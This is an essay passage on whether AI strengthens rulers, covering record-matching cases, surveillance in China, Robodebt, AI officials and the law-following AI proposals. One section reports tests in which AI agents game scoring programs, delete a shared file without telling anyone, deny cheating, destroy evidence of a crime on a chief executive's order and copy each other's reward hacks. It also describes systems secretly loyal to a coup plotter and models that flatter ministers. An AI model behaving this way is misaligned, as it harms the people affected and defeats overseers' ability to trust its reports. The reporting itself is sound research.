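The US government could have linked its files long before modern AI. In the 1960s, officials proposed a computerised centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably using Social Security numbers. The public objected, and Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal records. A 1988 law required written agreements before agencies matched records by computer. Files mostly stayed apart because of the law and public opinion, not because linking them was too expensive.

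In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to help states check whether registered voters were citizens. Less than two months later, the Department of Homeland Security launched an expanded version of SAVE, a system for checking immigration status. The new version also covered people who were citizens by birth, drew on Social Security records, and let officials search for many people at once. States made about 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026, according to government figures reported by Hutzler (2026) in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*.

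In June 2026, a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, struck down the new system. She ruled in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that it broke both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and found that the agencies had known the citizenship data was unreliable. Social Security files can still list people as foreigners years after they become citizens, and some citizens lost their voter registration as a result. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The true error rate may have been higher, since some of the others may have been citizens who had not yet proved it.

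An appeals court upheld the ruling that the SAVE system disclosed Social Security data illegally, according to EPIC, a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs. But in September 2026 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government use SAVE for now, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026) reported. The decision also lets officials use SAVE to help compile lists of each state's adult citizens, a project that NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) calls unprecedented.

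Court cases over tax records have also had different results. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the tax agency, the IRS, for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million taxpayers and received more than 47,000 matches. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to halt the agreement behind the request, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). Two days later, a judge found that the IRS had broken privacy law by sharing data on tens of thousands of taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). These rulings don't necessarily conflict. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the appeals court was not considering how the IRS had actually shared the data.

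In a separate case in September, the same appeals court kept a block on the sharing in place. The judges objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking individual cases, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

In a third dispute, Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that the government's personnel office had broken the law by giving DOGE access to records on tens of millions of past, present and aspiring federal employees. She found no credible reason for the access but had not yet decided on a remedy, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that another New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients'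 details with Homeland Security and other agencies, because the groups that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

The SAVE and IRS cases involved matching records, which does not require modern AI. They suggest that a government wants to know more about people, but they are weaker evidence that AI has helped it do so. AI could still make joined files much more useful by letting officials search the letters and case notes in them as well as the names and numbers.

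The cases also suggest that courts do limit governments, but slowly. By the time the judges ruled, states had already run tens of millions of searches and ICE had the addresses. A court can forbid further use of the data and order an agency to delete its copies, but it cannot make officials forget what they have learned or act as though they had never used it.

### Surveillance in China

China offers some evidence that better information can help a government control people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of unrest across the country with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. They found that police bought more of these systems after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

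The second finding is harder to establish because police may buy cameras where they expect trouble, so places with more cameras could have more protests even if the cameras work. The study therefore used the weather, since people protest more in good weather and police purchases don't affect it. Suppose a run of fine days normally leads to ten extra protests in a region. If it leads to only six where police have bought a lot of facial recognition, the technology may have prevented the other four. Beraja and colleagues found a difference of this kind.

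The study is now dated, because its data comes from the 2010s, when these systems could recognise faces but could not make sense of a conversation. It also used news reports to count unrest, so the effect would look larger than it was if the authorities in places with more cameras also kept more protests out of the news. The study is still better evidence than anything we have from Pylos or Umma.

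Xinjiang, a region in western China, shows what officials can do with linked files when no court stops them. Police there used a platform that combined data from checkpoints, phones and other sources to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the grounds included lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. According to a police bulletin that journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which in practice meant detention camps, and arrested another 706. The platform saved officials the work of deciding whom to investigate, but officials still needed police to detain people and camps to hold them.

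Even this kind of government has trouble learning whether people support it. Farrell and Shalizi cite research arguing that a regime that punishes open dissent removes the examples an AI system could use to learn to predict it. If frightened people stop saying what they think, their messages will look much the same whether they support the government or not. This probably makes it harder to foresee a revolt than to track known opponents, whose faces and phones the police can follow regardless of what they say.

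### When the record is wrong

A government does not need accurate information to have power over someone. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, and the central government took grain that was not surplus. More than 30 million people starved. Two more recent cases, from the Netherlands and Australia, involved automated systems much simpler than today's AI.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications by risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

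The rules made mistakes very expensive. If a family received €10,000 for childcare but could not prove that it had paid €300 of the cost itself, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Families lost their savings and homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model affected whom officials investigated, but the all-or-nothing rule and the officials' readiness to see fraud caused much of the harm.

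Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two seemed to disagree, the system often divided the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The system averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, an income of A$1,000 reduces it to zero. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

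The scribes of Ur simplified in a similar way when they treated every month as 30 days and charged workers for days that didn't exist. In Australia, people who received these demands had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

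In both countries, the official record counted as true until the person it described could show otherwise. The petitioner at Sippar faced the same difficulty after an official broke his tablets. A person can lose more to a false record than to an accurate one, because an accurate record limits the claim to what the person owes.

But these errors did not make either government stronger for long. The Dutch cabinet fell, and Australia had to return the money it had collected and pay compensation. Voters, courts and journalists could expose the mistakes, though only after years of harm. The families in Xinjiang had no comparable way to correct the police platform.

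### Do newer systems make fewer mistakes?

On many tasks they clearly do. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, face-recognition software failed to find the right person in a database in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Current AI systems are also far better than the software behind Robodebt at reading payslips or noticing that someone worked for only half the year.

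But Robodebt failed because its method relied on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight, even though the computer divided by 26 correctly. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the method was probably unlawful. A better system would have helped only if officials had wanted to use it to find out what people actually earned. Similarly, no improvement to the software of SAVE, which is in use now, can fix a citizenship record that is out of date.

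The number of mistakes also depends on how many people a government checks. Suppose a state runs 10 million voters through a system and 1,000 of them are not citizens. The system flags 99% of the non-citizens, or 990 people. The table shows the results at three error rates for citizens.

| Citizens wrongly flagged | Number of citizens flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 91% |
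| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 9% |

Even if a system is right about 99.9% of citizens, nine in ten of the people it flags here would be citizens. If it made a tenth as many of these errors, about half of the people it flags would still be citizens. Because AI makes each check cheap, governments may run many more checks, which could cancel out some or all of the improvement.

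The public cannot tell how often the US government's own AI systems make mistakes. Agencies are supposed to describe how they tested each high-impact use, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. Agencies can also avoid these rules by deciding that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. That leaves out cases where an official makes the final decision but nearly always accepts the system's recommendation, as a busy official might.

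Greater accuracy would protect people from some of these harms and expose them to others. Someone wrongly accused of owing money would benefit if the government knew more about her, but a system that made fewer mistakes would also be more likely to find someone hiding from the police for attending a protest.

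## Whether AI officials would remove a check on rulers

Rulers have always had to act through people who could resist their orders. The kings of Ur relied on scribes and foremen. Even with a perfectly accurate police database, a modern ruler needs people to draw up the list of suspects, sign the warrants and make the arrests, and any of them can refuse, work slowly, warn a journalist or resign. If AI systems took over this work and did none of these things, a ruler might need only a handful of people for what used to take thousands.

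### The case for worrying about obedient officials

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) predicts that AI will strengthen the US president at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policies prevent it. The executive branch has more work to give to AI than the other two branches do, and it has a single leader, while members of Congress must agree before they can act. AI could also apply the president's wishes consistently at every level of government, whereas orders now pass through many layers of officials who may misunderstand them or quietly interpret them in their own way.

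The most direct risk is that AI officials would resist unlawful orders less than human officials do. American civil servants have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and they may fear that a later president will prosecute them if they obey. They also have political and moral commitments. By default, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) has none of these reasons to refuse, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government agents for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

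Leaks would also become rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues list five scandals that came out because soldiers or officials talked: the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the secret history of that war known as the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, and Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican criminals. Government AI would have to be designed to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work. In most of these cases, though, the leak came after the harm, and leaks have done more to bring punishment and reform than to prevent abuses. A soldier reported My Lai to Congress a year after the killings.

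AI could also act faster than courts can. Suppose a government unlawfully decides to stop a million people's benefits, and a judge takes ten working days to stop it. In that time, 100 officials who each close 20 cases a day would close 20,000. An AI system might close all one million before anyone files a lawsuit. But ordinary software could already act faster than courts, as Australia's Robodebt showed, so AI's obedience would be a bigger change than its speed.

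Finally, it might be hard to tell who acted. If somebody hacks a rival politician's files, investigators may not be able to show that a government AI system did it, or on whose orders. Human spies already hide behind false identities, but a prosecutor can offer one a deal to testify.

The fewer officials an illegal order needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or leak it. As a rough example, suppose an order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 3 people, the chance is about 73%. Real officials influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but AI wouldn't have to replace every official to weaken this check.

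O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose AI in government, and some of them want it to have a large role. An elected president with obedient officials could carry out more of what voters chose. Resistance from officials can also protect abuses. For decades, local registrars in the American South kept Black citizens from voting despite the Constitution, and registrars who obeyed it would have been better.

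### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. People who stage a coup normally need many soldiers and officials to obey them, or at least to stand aside. The paper describes several ways AI could reduce that need. A leader could have AI systems built to be loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone involved in building the systems could secretly make them loyal to himself, while everyone else believed they were neutral. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far more capable than anything its opponents had. Davidson discusses the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

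Any of these could help someone take over the armed forces, build a new force, or remove the checks on an elected government one at a time. The last seems likely to become possible first, because it mostly involves office work, while armies still depend on soldiers. Unlike an obedient civil service, secret loyalty could endanger the ruler himself. A president who replaced reluctant officials with AI would be safer from them but more exposed to anyone who had tampered with the systems.

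### How often officials have stopped a ruler

The argument assumes that human officials do restrain rulers. O'Keefe and colleagues give examples but do not count how often this happens. Such cases would be hard to count, because a minister who drops a plan after an official privately advises against it leaves little record.

Some refusals have clearly mattered. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a politician, as head of government. Senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and within three hours enough members had got inside to vote against martial law. The court that later removed Yoon from office gave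 some of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Other refusals only delayed what the officials opposed. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next in line fired the prosecutor that evening. But public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later. In February 2025, two security officials at the US foreign aid agency refused to let DOGE staff into restricted areas. The administration put the officials on leave, and the DOGE staff got in anyway.

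Often almost no one refuses. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men to shoot the Jews of the village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted the offer at first. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

Officials therefore seem to be a real but unreliable check on rulers. They were most effective in Berlin and Seoul, where many people resisted at once and a strike or a parliament backed them up. Replacing them with AI would remove something valuable, though how much would be lost depends partly on how the AI behaves.

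### Do AI agents do as they are told?

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

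Models differ widely on this test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average cheating rate of 20 models over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. At these rates, a government that ran 10,000 such tasks would get about 80 cases of cheating from the best model and 6,280 from the worst. The real numbers would probably be lower, since most office work offers fewer chances to cheat than a test designed to detect it.

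Telling AI models not to cheat only partly works. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Stricter warnings greatly reduced the cheating but did not end it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

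So AI agents are not perfectly obedient, but this sort of disobedience would be a nuisance to rulers and everyone else, and it does nothing to protect the public. An agent that fakes a result is more like a storekeeper who pads his accounts than an official who refuses to sign an illegal arrest warrant.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested something closer to an unlawful order. Sixteen models played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional company and had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive in the basement, and was bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive then wrote that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and told the agent to delete the employee's messages.

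Each model faced this situation ten times. Seven models deleted evidence every time and four never did. Across all 160 runs, the agents deleted evidence in 105 and tried to get help for the employee in only 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accounted for ten of those 16. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, obeyed the chief executive all ten times. This suggests a developer can change how its models respond to such orders.

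The experiment dates from January 2026, and newer models have replaced those it tested. It had no human comparison, and some models may have realised they were being tested. But it is still useful evidence against assuming either that AI would always obey an unlawful order or that it would usually refuse.

Eleven of the sixteen models deleted evidence in either all ten runs or none. If a ruler employs twenty human officials, any of them might object, but twenty copies of one model may behave more like a single official. The model would either comply in every office or refuse in every office, and refusing would be a stronger check than most civil services have ever provided.

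A ruler who wanted an illegal order carried out could also try several AI models, or several ways of phrasing the order, until one worked. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that under identical conditions, compliance with a regulation differed by 46 percentage points across twelve models. Demands from managers and financial incentives both caused large failures, and models differed in which kinds of pressure led them to break the rules. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply with the regulation. People are harder to test in this way, because someone who refuses an illegal order also remembers it.

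AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Human officials copy each other too, but the result suggests that a government could not get independent checks simply by having many agents watch one another.

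### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

If developers can change how models respond to illegal orders, governments could require them to do so. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They distinguish agents that serve their user only within the law from "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search the car.

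The proposal would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, and would require their designers to make them obey those duties. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in government might first have to show that it followed the law. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that the test should include cases where someone instructs the agent to break the law.

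O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, think this matters most in government because legal action after the fact is a weak restraint on officials. For example, officials often have legal immunity, the government may pay their damages, and a president can pardon them. An AI agent has even less to fear from legal action, since nobody can send it to prison. The restraint would therefore have to work before the agent acts.

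Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. Current models make this unnecessary because they can read statutes and court decisions and apply them to new facts. The harder problem is deciding whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow.

*Law-Following AI* imagines a president in 2032 who orders military AI agents to kill an election rival by hacking his campaign bus. Any reasonable reading of the law forbids this. But governments that do something dubious usually have a lawyer's opinion that it is legal. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and it later withdrew the main memo. An agent that deferred to the government's own lawyers would have gone along with the waterboarding.

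An agent could instead try to predict court rulings, but courts disagree and change their minds. A law-following agent running SAVE, the citizenship-checking system, would presumably have stopped when a judge ruled against the system in June 2026 and restarted when the Supreme Court intervened that September. An agent that predicted the Supreme Court's decision might never have stopped, although the June ruling was binding at the time.

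Obeying specific court orders is therefore a more promising starting point than judging legality in general. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could obey such orders automatically. A court order names the people who must comply and usually says what they must do, so it leaves less to interpret. But obeying court orders would not help with secret actions, because no court would know about them.

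Obeying the law too strictly would also cause problems. Participants in the workshop pointed out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that legislators pass some rules without expecting them to be applied rigidly. *Law-Following AI* doesn't ask for perfect obedience, and would let agents take some legal risks. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes language models that refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model like that would be a poor check on a ruler who could change the law. Much of what the worst governments did was legal under their own laws, and some of the officials we now admire for resisting them broke the law.

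Law-following AI would protect people best where courts are independent and legislators can't simply legalise an abuse. Even there, some person or company has to write the training instructions and check that nobody has altered them, and that role carries a good deal of power.

### What Britain and the United States have handed over

Neither government is close to replacing most of its officials with AI. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" the American executive branch, though they expect this to change. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The federal workforce shrank by about 300,000 in 2025, but mainly because the Trump administration pushed or paid people to leave, not because AI had taken over their work.

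British civil servants use AI mainly to write, summarise and sort. In late 2024, the government gave 20,000 of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. In 2025, a government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

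These British figures come from models much weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of what AI could now do in a ministry. They also exclude secret work in defence and intelligence. A 2025 law relaxed Britain's restrictions on fully automated decisions, but people affected by an important decision can still ask for a human to review it.

The check on rulers depends on whether their orders must pass through someone who might refuse. An official who uses AI to summarise a file can still object to what happens next, although one who relies on the summary can object only to what it mentions. When a system stops a payment or flags a voter automatically, there may be nobody to object until the person affected complains. Both governments have handed over far more work like summarising to AI than decisions to use force.

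### The Chancellor Trap

AI that summarises and drafts documents could also weaken the ruler. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a leader can keep the formal right to decide while losing control to whatever prepares the decisions. Niu draws the idea from imperial China, where emperors could not read everything and depended on people who selected and drafted documents for them.

In 207 BCE, near the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed it was a horse, and those who said it was a deer later faced prosecution. After that, few officials would contradict Zhao Gao, so the emperor could no longer rely on them for the truth. The story comes from a historian who wrote about a century later, and it may have been embellished.

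In the eighth century, Tang emperors began sending urgent military orders through palace eunuchs, who were faster than the regular bureaucracy. The eunuchs gradually gained control over which reports the emperor saw first. They could then influence his decisions without forging anything, because a famine report that arrived after he had approved a military campaign could not affect that decision.

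The Ming case is closest to what officials now do with AI. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to run the government himself. His successors couldn't keep up with the paperwork, and secretaries began attaching to each document a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink, but approving a draft was much easier than writing a new answer. The dynasty's official history complained that emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

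Niu thinks AI could do all of this at once. A system that searches the files determines which documents a minister sees, and a polished AI draft is tempting to sign. AI can also flatter. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model may therefore learn to tell a minister that a bad plan is good, even if no one threatens it the way Zhao Gao threatened the officials.

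The comparison has limits. Ming emperors could still ruin or kill the men who drafted for them, and in 1548 one emperor had his former senior secretary, Xia Yan, executed. A president can also replace an AI system or have a second one check it, which is cheaper and faster than finding another trustworthy minister. But these options help only if the president has reason to suspect a problem and the two systems don't have the same flaws.

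Niu's modern evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using 80 observations, and found that when a country put more government services online, the public record was less likely to include any AI failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of online services went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. Chance alone would produce a result this strong slightly less than one time in ten. Niu accepts that the result could mean either that digital governments hide their failures or that they have fewer of them.

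Niu also cites Robodebt as a case where an automated system kept the Australian government from seeing the harm it was causing. That seems only partly right. The system made complaints easier to ignore, but the government's own lawyers had already warned about the method.

If Niu is right, a ruler with AI officials might be less powerful than O'Keefe and colleagues fear, but everyone else would gain little. Power would pass to whoever configured the system, or to nobody in particular, and either would be harder for ordinary people to hold to account than a president. Zhao Gao eventually forced his emperor to kill himself, and the people of Qin gained nothing from the emperor's weakness.

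Niu proposes several remedies. Systems would keep a record of the documents they left out and why. Officials would have to look at the evidence before approving an important draft, and each recommendation would come with a case against it. People who did not build the system would decide whether it was safe to use. Niu admits that these steps would slow the government down. They would also require many officials with the time to read the omitted documents and the freedom to object.

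## Whether rulers using AI would still need the people they rule

Most people are not officials and never have the chance to refuse an illegal order, but rulers have needed them in other ways. Officials at Umma needed the workers on their lists to dig canals, and the palace at Pylos could demand textiles only because people wove them. Records helped rulers take more goods and labour, but both still came from people, who could work badly, hide part of the harvest or run away.

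Early written records gave rulers more control over people whose work they still needed. AI might do that work itself. If it could grow the food, build the weapons and guard the palace, a ruler would not need most of the population for these tasks, and people could lose the power they get from being able to refuse to work.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence in this way without a coup or any plot by AI systems. The argument has six steps:

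1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because nothing would run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Economies, states and cultures already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
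5. Trouble in one area spreads to others. A company with more money, for example, can buy more influence over the law.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The answer depends largely on the claim that people have influence because others need their work. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century. Because workers have money, businesses have a reason to make what workers want. Governments have a similar reason to look after the people who pay taxes and serve in the army, and even dictators need people to run the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

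People could lose this influence without anyone intending it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that does the same may fall behind its neighbours. Power might then pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to any ruler.

The claim is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work. The final step is the least convincing. If AI made a country ten times richer, feeding everyone would take a much smaller share of its income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI might outbid people for land and energy. But the first three steps are enough to leave people with very little power, even if they eat well. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related danger, that AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions,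 as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome.

### Would income from AI be like income from oil?

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. A rentier state gets most of its income from oil or another resource, so it has much less financial reason to look after its people. Drago and Laine expect governments that live off AI to behave the same way.

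Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 per pupil and raises each pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $18,000, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the school. If AI does the jobs those pupils would have had, the extra earnings disappear and the ruler loses $10,000 on each pupil. A ruler who cares about children might still keep the school open.

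Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs clerks and soldiers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the clerks and soldiers, and it doesn't run out.

But the owner of an oil field can keep everyone else out of it, while rival companies can build similar AI systems. If several companies sell similar systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Most of the gain then goes to customers, which leaves less profit to fund a government. The comparison with oil therefore works best if only a few companies can afford to compete.

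### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

Both arguments assume that people won rights partly because rulers needed them. The history in Stasavage's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) partly supports this. He calls a society an "early democracy" if its ruler had to govern with a council or assembly whose members did not depend on him. Europeans found such councils among the Huron of North America, for example. These councils were more common where a society was small enough for people to meet, where the ruler did not know how much people produced, and where he needed them more than they needed him. People who could easily move away were in an especially good position.

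A bureaucracy gave rulers another option, because officials they chose could measure fields, collect taxes and raise soldiers without anyone's consent. Stasavage considers writing the most important technique behind this.

Medieval European kings had little bureaucracy. Philip the Fair, who ruled France from 1285 to 1314, had only a few dozen permanent central officials and had to negotiate with one local group after another for money. By Stasavage's estimates, the governments of China in 1086 and Iraq in 850 took more than ten times as large a share of economic output as those of England and France around 1300. The Arab conquerors of Iraq came from a society that governed through councils, but they took over a working tax bureaucracy and soon had little need to consult anyone.

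All these rulers still lived off their subjects' work, so being needed did not by itself give people power. To bargain, people also had to be able to withhold their work. In Stasavage's account of colonial North America, land was plentiful and workers were scarce. The companies running the colonies had to offer British settlers a share in government, starting with an assembly at Jamestown in 1619, because settlers could stay at home or move on. The same scarcity gave colonists a reason to enslave Africans, who had no such choice.

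This history weakens the claim that governments serve people because they need them, but it offers little reassurance about AI. People can't put pressure on a ruler by refusing to work or by leaving if the ruler has no use for their work. Those who want to leave also need another country to take them, and that country may not need workers either.

Other things may also explain why some early states became autocratic. Stasavage himself thinks chance played a large part in Iraq, where conquerors arriving a century earlier would have found no bureaucracy to take over. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* also concludes that early states outside Europe tended to lead to autocracy, but attributes this to strong local states limiting European colonisation and the institutions that came with it. If so, how ancient rulers raised taxes may explain less of the pattern.

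Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) examined the source of rulers' income more directly in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*. They used evidence such as palaces, public squares and inscriptions to score 40 cases from 31 societies on how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part. Rulers who relied more on mines, trade routes, war booty, and royal or slave estates tended to be more autocratic. Differences in this kind of income accounted statistically for about 54% of the variation in the scores, while population accounted for 11%. Teotihuacan in Mexico had about 80,000 people, according to ASU News' *Deep history of democracy* (2026), yet it scored as more collective than the Maya cities of Tikal and Copán.

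A ruler who lived off AI would resemble one who owned a silver mine, since neither would depend on the people they ruled for that income. But the link between outside income and autocracy is only a correlation, based on cases the researchers scored themselves. Outside income may have made rulers autocratic, or autocrats may have been better at seizing mines. The study also complicates Stasavage's view of bureaucracy, because it found that officials chosen for ability were more common where people shared power, while those chosen for family ties or loyalty were more common under autocrats.

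### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Modern oil states provide better data, though researchers have disagreed about how to interpret it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil had more authoritarian governments. The same was true outside the Middle East and for exports of other minerals, but not for exports of other commodities.

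Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as more education, that often lead to democracy.

Comparing countries this way can mislead, because they differ in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy when it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that resources made countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied heavily on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

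Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, so data from most of the two centuries could reveal little about oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Those countries' governments then took over the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms.

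The timing fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with oil, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo studied their 53 countries without a comparison group. Many of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

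Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because oil money can free a government from depending on its people only if the government gets the money. But Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and the evidence for the later period covers only about 25 years and mostly concerns why autocracies last. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. The history of oil therefore gives more reason to worry about AI in existing autocracies than in established democracies.

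### Votes, property and force

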